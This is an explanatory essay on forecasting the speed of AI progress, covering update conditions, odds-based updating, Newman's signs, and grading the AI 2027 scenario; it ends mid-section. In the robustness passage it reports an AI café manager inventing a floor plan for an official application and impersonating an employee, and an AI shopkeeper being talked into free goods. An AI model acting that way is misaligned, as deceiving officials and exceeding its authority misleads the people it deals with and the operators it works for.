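# Stating in advance what would change your mind about the speed of AI progress

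## What an update condition is and how far it should move a forecast

An update condition is a statement, made in advance, that a particular observation by a particular date would move a forecast in a stated direction by a stated amount. Some people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) write such statements because their forecasts differ by decades and new results rarely settle the disagreement, since each side can usually interpret a result to suit its own view. For example, a forecaster who expects slow progress might write that she will double the odds she gives to fast progress if an independent laboratory finds, by the end of 2027, that an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work unaided.

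In the fast scenario, AI soon does most AI research and transforms the economy within a few years. In the slow scenario, AI's capabilities, or their effects, grow over decades, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Most forecasters expect something in between, but these two scenarios are enough to show how an update condition works and where it can go wrong.

### Three different speeds

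People who argue about the speed of AI progress often mean different things by it. Some mean growth in capabilities, or what the best systems can do at all. Researchers measure this mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that each model attempts under the same scoring rules. A score on one benchmark means little outside it, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines 40 of them into its Capabilities Index. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin says that progress on the index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and has been two to three times faster since September 2024, though he grants that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller jump.

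METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time). A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. At the start of 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that a model completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon every time, a third some of the time and a third never.

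How much AI speeds up AI research is a separate question, usually measured by uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up human work. With an uplift of 2, a programmer does two days' work in one. Uplift on some tasks speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor, because the tasks that AI can't speed up come to take most of the time, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the job takes 55% of its original time, so the overall speedup is only about 1.8 times.

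METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much larger increase in self-reported staff productivity than in the pace of AI progress. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The self-reports may well be too high, and METR tentatively attributes only about 80% of the faster growth to AI. Still, at Anthropic, a condition about staff productivity would have come true long before one about the pace of progress.

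Diffusion, the spread of the technology into use by people, firms and institutions, can lag far behind capability. Steve Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, warns that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests could slow adoption across the economy without being evidence of slow technical progress, as long as they do not obstruct AI development itself. He adds that if inertia in particular is the obstacle, AI may still be too inflexible to fit into existing work, in which case slow adoption is evidence about capability.

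Revenue is awkward evidence for the same reason. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the leading AI company's revenue as one guide to capability because it found that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. It concedes that revenue also depends on how much of their computing power companies devote to serving customers, and at what margin. AI can also perform differently at work than on benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from in-house data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends suggest. Both companies have strong reasons to adopt AI and the skill to do it, so slow adoption can hardly explain the whole gap. Some of it probably comes from what benchmarks leave out.

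### How far apart the forecasts lie

Forecasters mostly state their views as medians, the dates by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has long used a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave his median for this milestone as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved slightly earlier.

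Their simplest calculation shows where such a date comes from. It subtracts one from the uplift, since an uplift of exactly 1 means no help, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the late spring of 2028. A doubling time of eight months would move the date back by about a year, so a forecast of this kind can look more precise than it is.

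On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much more alarming forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a good deal. A company reaches this milestone, roughly, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes METR's figures seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 lower in *Quickly, There's No Time*, at under 50%, though "not so far under".

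The Forecasting Research Institute got a very different answer from its standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade such predictions, gives 2050 as the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Lee reports that the panel's definition required AI to surpass the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. According to the Institute's own summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), 2050 is the median among futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, well before METR's report.

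The mid-2028 and 2050 forecasts are more than 21 years apart. Some of that gap comes from the difference in milestones rather than disagreement about speed, since writing software for one AI company is a much smaller task than doing nearly all non-physical work. The automation of all white-collar work is a fairer match for the panel's definition of AGI, but the disagreement is still large, with one forecast giving it roughly even odds before 2028 while the panel's median for AGI is 2050.

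Wording alone can move a date by more than that. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The median answer was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Those milestones sound almost alike, but the medians are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey do not claim to know why.

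### What a complete condition contains

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI. As Lee points out, nobody can say what evidence would settle such a forecast. To avoid this problem, an update condition needs five parts: the observation, the threshold, the deadline, the judge and the size of the update.

An update condition has to name something that people other than the forecaster can observe. Newman thinks the most important question is how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubts that anyone outside the leading companies will be able to tell. METR did get inside access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An outsider whose condition is about research speed must therefore largely trust METR's conclusion or choose a more public but less relevant condition.

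An update condition is easier to test if it includes a threshold. One of Newman's signs of fast progress in early 2025 was a model that "consistently wows people", and two honest observers could easily differ on whether a model had done that. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives an example with a threshold, a horizon of 8 hours at 50% reliability on METR's tasks. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that detailed ones are worth making even when each is improbable. The case for detail is stronger for update conditions, because a vague sign will probably appear in both the slow and fast scenarios, so seeing it is only weak evidence for either.

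If an update condition has no deadline, the forecaster can keep saying "not yet" and never has to change the forecast because a sign failed to appear.

The judge applies written rules, known as resolution criteria, to decide whether the event has happened. Benaich graded his ten predictions of the year before and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. He counted a prediction with several conditions as right only if it met all of them. A looser rule would have produced a quite different record, because half of the predictions were partly right. The criteria may also have to specify the method of analysis. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. A condition of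 "more than 1.5 times" that didn't name a method could therefore be judged either met or unmet.

An update condition differs from an ordinary forecast in stating in advance how far a result should move someone's view. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. She specified the observation, the date and the measuring organisation, and her percentiles can serve as thresholds. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra already judged her forecast much too conservative. But even a good forecast of horizons leaves open how a surprise should change anyone's view of AGI.

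An update condition is in effect a pair of conditional forecasts, one for the case in which the sign appears and one for the case in which it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to show how conditional questions differ from ordinary ones. "Will the Democrats win?" is an ordinary question, and "if they win, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash?" is a conditional one. People who ask a conditional question about a policy usually want to know what the policy would cause, which a conditional probability alone cannot show. An update condition avoids this problem because the sign only has to be evidence for the scenario, not a cause of it. A high score on a test, for example, counts as evidence for the fast scenario because the score is more probable if that scenario is true.

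### Why falsification asks too much

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The claim that the fast scenario has a 30% chance rules out nothing. The fast scenario itself, as people actually hold it, also rules out nothing, because they allow that any particular sign might come late or take another form. Popper knew that probability statements were a problem for his view, and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory forbade them, but few signs of AI progress are close to that improbable.

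One attempt to meet his standard is *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. The post usefully restates Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, and describes what would have to happen in the years before 2027 if the prediction were on course. But if early 2027 passes without powerful AI, only the date is refuted, and someone who believes in fast progress can move to 2028 with a modest loss of confidence. Falsification isn't designed to determine how large that loss should be.

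### Updating by odds

Write F for the fast scenario, S for the slow one and E for the appearance of the sign before the deadline. The probability that F is true and the sign appears is P(F) × P(E | F), where P(E | F) is the probability of the sign if F is true. For the slow scenario the corresponding product is P(S) × P(E | S). Once the sign has appeared, these are the only possibilities left, and the ratio between them gives the new odds:

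P(F | E) / P(S | E) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | S)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one scenario than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast scenario 30% and the slow one 70%, or odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the sign has a 60% chance of appearing by the deadline if the fast scenario is true and a 15% chance if the slow one is. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. If the sign appears, her odds become 12 to 7, and the fast scenario's probability rises to 12/19, or about 63%.

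If the deadline passes without the sign, she updates on the probability of its absence, which is 40% under the fast scenario and 85% under the slow one. Her odds become 3 × 0.40 to 7 × 0.85, or 1.2 to 5.95, and the probability of the fast scenario falls to 17%. If seeing the sign would have raised that probability, not seeing it must lower it, because a sign that is more likely to appear in one scenario is less likely to be missing there. The drop is larger the more probable the sign was under the fast scenario. Had she thought it 95% probable there, its absence would have taken her from 30% to about 2.5%.

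Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025, and in August of that year he wrote that such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. Models had not reached that horizon, which counted against very fast progress. However, METR's horizons had been doubling about every 135 days during 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, which counted mildly for progress somewhat faster than before. He would have had trouble recording both updates if he had considered only two scenarios.

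Before the deadline, the forecaster can calculate her chance of seeing the sign as 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 28.5%. Her forecast will rise to 63% if she sees it and fall to 17% if she doesn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 30%, which is her current forecast. This is called conservation of expected evidence. The smaller chance of a large move up balances the larger chance of a small move down, so she can't expect the evidence to move her forecast in either direction on average. A forecaster who feels sure that next year's results will shorten her timelines should shorten them now.

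A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast of the automated coder. The project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the forecast could easily widen. Her uncertainty in the example follows the same pattern. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. By this measure, her uncertainty starts at 0.21, falls to 0.14 if the sign is missing and rises to 0.23 if it appears, because 63% is closer to 50% than 30% is. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is about 0.17, which is lower than the starting value.

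Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argued that people who made major updates in response to METR's report must have been making a mistake before, because the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. That claim is too general under the conservation rule. A large update is correct when something happens that the forecaster thought improbable and that fits a rival hypothesis much better, as long as such surprises are as rare as her probabilities imply. Even the most aggressive version of AI Futures' August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR's figures, as Lifland and colleagues read them, implied that factor, and Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Given the 4%, a large update was right. Mowshowitz has a better case against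 the 4% itself, since he notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

Repeated forecast changes in the same direction are more suspicious than one large change. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the general public, AI experts and he himself had all underestimated the pace of progress. These errors count less against the forecasters than independent errors would. The forecasts all concern one technology over the same 18 months, so one surprise could have made most of them wrong.

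The likelihood ratio does not depend on where a person starts, but the resulting change in probability does. The same sign, with the same 60% and 15%, does the following to three people:

| Fast scenario before | If the sign appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 30% | 63% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 65% |

It is therefore better to state the size of an update as a likelihood ratio, or to give the starting probability along with the final one. The table also shows that two people can both update correctly, in the same direction, without moving closer to agreement. The sceptic and the enthusiast begin 75 points apart, and if the sign appears they end 77 points apart.

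Several signs together can move a forecast further than one can. A second sign with a ratio of 4 would take the forecaster from 63% to 87%, but only if it is independent of the first within each scenario, and often it isn't. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. But the same few people had estimated the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. Three signs related in this way should move a forecast more than one would, but much less than three independent signs.

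### Why the condition has to come first

The problem is that this arithmetic works just as well on likelihoods made up after the event. The forecaster whose sign has appeared should go to 63%. But after seeing the result, she may decide that the test used unusually tidy tasks, that a slow world could easily have produced the same score, and that the sign therefore had a 50% chance in the slow scenario rather than 15%. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.2 and she ends at 34%, having hardly moved. Her reasons may be good. Wiblin gives several good reasons to discount METR's time horizons, including that the tasks are cleanly specified and that the people who set the human times are unfamiliar with the code. But those reasons were available before the result, and she should have built them into the 15%. If she wrote that figure down in advance, she can still change her mind about it, but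 the change is visible and she has to argue for it.

A record of predictions also makes clear errors easier to notice. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that the time horizon on programming tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check looks about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he says his earlier published predictions make the error clear. Because Todd's March 2025 essay gave numbers for the end of 2026, he could tell that its forecast was too slow.

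Writing the condition down first does not improve the likelihoods. The 60% and the 15% are judgements, and someone who misunderstands how AI develops will commit to the wrong ones in good faith. When an early model from Lifland's group predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, he set his personal median at 2030 to allow for mistakes that nobody had found. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. It is sensible to allow for unknown errors, but the allowance has to include the possibility that progress will be faster than the model predicts as well as slower. Writing down a condition also doesn't help if the measure it relies on is unreliable near the threshold. METR's tasks have begun to have this problem now that the best models complete most of them. And a forecaster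 who writes twenty conditions can still mention only the ones whose results supported her view.

An event outside both scenarios may also occur. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is no longer a safe assumption. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown at the frontier, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the call. If the companies do slow down, a sign can fail to appear because nobody trained the model that would have produced it. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance that the sign is absent from 40% to 70% in the fast scenario and from 85% to 90% in the slow one. The missing sign then lowers the forecaster's probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 25%, whereas without the slowdown it would have lowered it to 17%. She could honestly make that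 correction afterwards, but someone who merely disliked the result could make the same one, so it is safer to write into the condition at the start what kind and length of pause would suspend it.

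## A fast and a slow scenario compared to find the signs that separate them

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Steve Newman, a programmer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, described the slowest path to AGI that he could make a good argument for and the fastest that he could take seriously. He then listed their differences as signs to watch. This is a sensible way to look for observations with a high likelihood ratio, since it excludes anything that happens on both paths. Nathan Labenz interviewed Newman about the tools he now builds for himself with AI in *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*.

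Newman used "AGI" to mean AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that appear in the future. That is a much harder milestone than the automated coder.

### The two paths

On the slow path, AI companies stop gaining much from larger models and more training text. Reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering, keep improving, but only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Such tasks are only part of most jobs, so the rest of the work limits the overall gain in productivity, as Amdahl's law describes. The same limit applies inside the AI companies, where AI about doubles the speed of the people looking for new ideas but doesn't come up with such ideas itself. Planning over long periods and finding information in the outside world both need breakthroughs, and a big one comes only every few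 years. By 2035, the furthest year Newman considered, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some industries, but the world still works much as it did before.

On the fast path, companies use machines to generate the training data they can no longer find. Computing power can then substitute for data, and increasingly for talent, as AI tools take over engineering work. For a time, AI is far better than people at mathematics and programming, but people still have to decide which research to do. AI lets them run so many experiments that they come across the missing ideas sooner. One such idea is continuous learning, which would let a model pick up skills while it works, as a new employee does, instead of only during training. Another would give models better access to knowledge stored outside them, such as notes they write and revise. AI must also learn to do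 messy work that can't be separated from its context. Newman had no clear idea how that could happen quickly, and assumed it because the fast path fails without it.

He estimated the date from the rate of past breakthroughs. About 22 months separated GPT-4 from o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and he counted one major breakthrough in that time. He thought AGI needed several more and would therefore take at least twice as long, or 44 months, which runs from January 2025 to the autumn of 2028. He had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 unless several kinds of luck coincided. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the count depends on what qualifies as major. Some commenters also doubted that a tenfold increase in research labour would require a breakthrough.

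### Nine signs and what happened to them

Newman doubted that outsiders could tell how much AI speeds up AI research, so he chose nine signs that the public can see. If the fast scenario was right, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026, which gives every sign a loose deadline. The table shows what else he specified.

| Sign | Number | Date of its own | Judge |
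|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beyond mathematics and code | Superhuman scores on very hard tests, as a possible extra | Another major step in 2025 | Benchmarks for the scores, users for the rest |
| Work outside the chat window | None | None | None |
| Robustness to mistakes and trickery | None | None | None |
| Agents in open environments | Plans lasting several hours | None | None |
| Real use on long tasks | None, only "progressively longer" | None | Users, by what they pay for |
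| Adoption beyond early users | None | None | None |
| A larger model | A leap like that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Preferably by the end of 2025 | None |
| Data-centre spending | Geometric growth, at no stated rate | None | Company accounts |
| Breakthroughs | About one a year | Every year | None |

**Reasoning.** Progress in mathematics came early. Newman had defined a superhuman score as one better than people would get if an elite specialist in the right field tackled each problem. By August 2025, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he judged AI's results on the very hard FrontierMath problems to be arguably superhuman. He added that the models mostly used obscure theorems or brute force.

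Reasoning spread more slowly to other work. In a January 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, whose podcast he hosts, Wiblin explains that people in the industry had hoped training on checkable problems would also improve performance on messier ones. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening, as the models got much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't organise an event.

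By July 2026 the results had improved. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025, and that graders now prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI graders have replaced the human ones, so the true improvement may be smaller, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The sign has probably appeared for well-defined tasks and remains doubtful for the rest.

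Newman's example of work outside the chat window was drafting a marketing campaign, for which an AI would have to search a company's files for the product details, the audience and the results of past campaigns. AA-Briefcase, a test launched in mid-2026, comes close to this, with a month of work in fields such as product management and thousands of disorganised input files. The best model, Fable 5, completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Nobody could have named this test in January 2025, and without earlier scores it can't show how fast AI is improving.

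The **robustness** sign covers both making fewer silly mistakes and resisting deliberate deception. In early 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* describes how customers talked Claude into discounts and even free goods. Claude announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A year later an AI manager called Mona was running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Mona invented a floor plan for an official application and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. These failures show carelessness and dishonesty more than gullibility, so the two cases don't show whether AI has become harder to trick. Newman could have made resistance to deception measurable by naming a fixed set of attacks and a maximum success rate for them.

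**Agents in open environments.** An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In August 2025 Newman judged that the previous 16 months had brought "very little progress on real-world agency". One of his examples was AI Village, a project in which AI models work on real-world goals for weeks. When the organisers asked the models to complete as many games as possible in a week, GPT-5 played Minesweeper about as well as chance and spent roughly five hours trying to share a spreadsheet.

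Agents did better in 2026, but still not well. The Stockholm café hired two baristas and served coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop with an AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Human-run cafés often fail too, so these losses are weaker evidence against AI than they look. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.

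**Real use on long tasks.** This sign appeared most clearly, at least for programmers. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, November 2025) described teams who reported that coding agents were making them more productive every week. In December, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, many programmers posted games and apps on social media that Claude had built from one short prompt in 10 or 20 hours of independent work.

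Newman also wanted users to find the cost worthwhile. In January Wiblin thought some agents cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. By July he had largely dropped this worry, because Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Still, a sign that requires only longer tasks, without saying how long, would probably have appeared in the slow scenario too.

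**Adoption beyond early users.** Newman wanted AI to fit itself into existing work as a new employee would. Claude Cowork, a version of Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, brought agents to millions more users, and by May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion. We can't tell from that figure how much came from new users and how much from early users who bought more. Today's models also soon stop getting better at a particular job, whereas a new employee improves over the first few months. Use has therefore spread without clear evidence of the flexibility Newman was looking for.

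**A larger model.** Newman wanted to see a model that was larger than its contemporaries and better on many fronts at once. In August 2025 he wasn't sure that any company had released a model larger than GPT-4, though he thought GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 might be somewhat larger. The sign came true in 2026, later than he preferred, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index showed about six months of progress in three months, then a return to the earlier rate over the next two. Wiblin thinks the model's size may explain the jump, but outsiders can't check the size, and the claim that it is about five times as large as the previous Opus models is a rumour.

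**Data-centre spending.** Geometric growth means growth by a similar percentage each year. Wiblin puts the largest technology companies' capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and says the world's available computing power is tripling every year. Over the past decade, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by around 30% a year. If both trends held, spending would have to roughly double each year (3 × 0.7 = 2.1). Prices may now be falling more slowly, since the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. If so, spending would have to grow even faster. The calculation is rough, but this sign has very probably come true.

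Rising research spending favours the fast path only slightly, however, because budgets also keep rising for some time on Newman's slow path. He says only that investors may pull back at some point. He also valued spending as a measure of the companies' confidence, which may be misplaced.

A better test is whether revenue catches up with investment. Wiblin estimates that the 2026 investment needs to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track to be earning revenue at a rate of over $200 billion a year by the end of the year. If current growth continues, by around 2032 AI will use so much of the world's supply of chips and electricity that its share can't keep growing as fast. Spending could then slow because of shortages, even if AI was still improving quickly.

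**Breakthroughs.** In the main text of the post, Newman requires a fundamentally new technique each year, comparable to the arrival of reasoning models, and says that an impressive new model is not enough. But Newman adds in a footnote that a breakthrough might emerge when steady improvement crosses an important threshold. Wiblin saw no progress on continuous learning before Opus 4.5 arrived, and the best explanation he has heard for the new agents is that more data and computing power made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. On that explanation, the agents count as a breakthrough under the footnote but not under the main text.

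### What a mixed result means

Anyone can score data-centre spending from published accounts once they have chosen a growth rate, and benchmarks can settle whether AI is superhuman at mathematics. The other signs depend to varying degrees on the reader's judgement. By late 2026 a strict reader might accept three of the nine signs: spending, the larger model and real use on long tasks. A generous reader could add reasoning, wider adoption and breakthroughs, but even six is not "more or less all" of them. Several of the signs also overlap. Better agents would lead to more work outside the chat window, longer tasks and wider adoption all at once, so the total overstates the amount of independent evidence.

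Newman said how he would interpret a mixed result. If AI fell short in only one or two respects, he thought its speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for it. He would take slow and unreliable progress on several signs as strong evidence that AGI was not close. The strict reading points towards AGI not being close, and the generous reading falls between the two conclusions.

Both of his paths include a period that looks like 2026, which makes them hard to tell apart. In each, AI is superhuman at mathematics and code before it masters messier work, but the gap lasts much longer on the slow path, for many years. Suppose a forecaster thinks a result this mixed had a 40% chance on the fast path and a 50% chance on the slow one. If she started at 30% for the fast path, she should drop only to about 26%.

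She would learn more from seeing whether the gap is closing. Wiblin regrets that no existing test can measure this, because clean and messy tasks are so different that nobody has found a common scale for them. He would change his view a lot if the AI-run shops started to make a profit and compete with human managers. This condition is much better than most of Newman's because we can check it against the shops' accounts, but it still needs a date.

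Newman left the speed-up of AI research off his list, but it may matter more than the nine signs he included. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were twelve times as productive, a figure that would have to be six times too high to fit the factor of two on Newman's slow path. However, the company's measured progress had sped up by far less than a factor of twelve.

### How expert opinion swung

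Expert opinion moved back and forth over these two years much more than the measured rate of progress did. At the start of 2025, reasoning models had led many people to expect AGI soon, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it in July 2031. By January 2026, their date had moved to November 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had also moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article.

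One good reason for this pessimism was a sign named in advance. Newman had written that if the benefits of reasoning models stayed mostly within mathematics, science and code through 2025, that would suggest a slower path, and for most of the year they did. Other reasons emerged only later. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate without many more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the old kind, but he had little data.

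The arrival of coding agents then changed opinions. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. The developer Simon Willison thought that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 marked an inflection point. Within weeks of recording his article on the new pessimism, Wiblin had to add an update. He suspected that opinion had overshot in both directions, and suggested that AI had become good enough for ordinary workplaces without necessarily improving any faster. A product that improves steadily can suddenly gain many users when it first becomes worth using.

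By July Wiblin had brought his own AGI forecast forward by about a year, for five reasons. Two of them, useful agents and the jump with Mythos, closely match signs on Newman's list. A third, the lower cost of long thinking, relates to Newman's requirement that users find long tasks worth paying for. The fourth, revenue growth, wasn't on the list. The fifth, Anthropic's reports of faster research, concerns the question that Newman thought outsiders couldn't judge. Wiblin's one reason to expect AGI later was AI's continuing trouble with messy work, which Newman had mentioned several times.

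The sceptics of October 2025 did less well. Many had argued that AI could not do significant jobs without continuous learning, or until it was a hundred times more reliable. Anyone who held that view and then shortened her forecast in December had either named the wrong obstacle or been persuaded by something else. Both are forgivable, but she should say which, so that others know what would change her mind next time.

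The forecasts of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, show how hard such changes are to interpret. He put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, at around 2030 in May 2026, and later at 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). In April he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. Progress in agents explains part of his growing confidence, but he also admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus sides with what Hassabis said in January, that AGI must match every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and that current systems were "nowhere near" it.

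In September Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, went further and said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. By Newman's definition, which people can at least check, AGI had not arrived, because AI plainly could not yet replace people in 95% of economic activity.

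Opinion was still changing on 19 November, when Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The reason this time was that AI is speeding up research, which was not one of Newman's nine signs.

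## Grading the AI 2027 scenario against events

Most of Newman's signs have no number or date of their own, but *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, has many of both. Its dated sections ("Mid 2025", "Late 2025" and so on) cover the next few years and give figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other things that can be checked later. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American AI company is leading. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building data centres that will let it train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4 took, and it concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Coding becomes fully automatic in early 2027, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person.

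The authors did not all think these were the most likely dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced the scenario as a story they hoped would "rhyme with reality". One author, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that progress would be at least that fast. Later in 2025 a member of the team, replying to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, gave the authors' median dates as roughly 2028 to 2033. Events could therefore run well behind the scenario without surprising its authors.

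### From a story to a multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. The forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. They express the speed as a pace multiplier, the measured speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

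The last step is simple arithmetic. The scenario starts in about April 2025, and the authors place full coding automation at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. At a multiplier of m, the same progress takes 1.75/m years:

arrival date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / m

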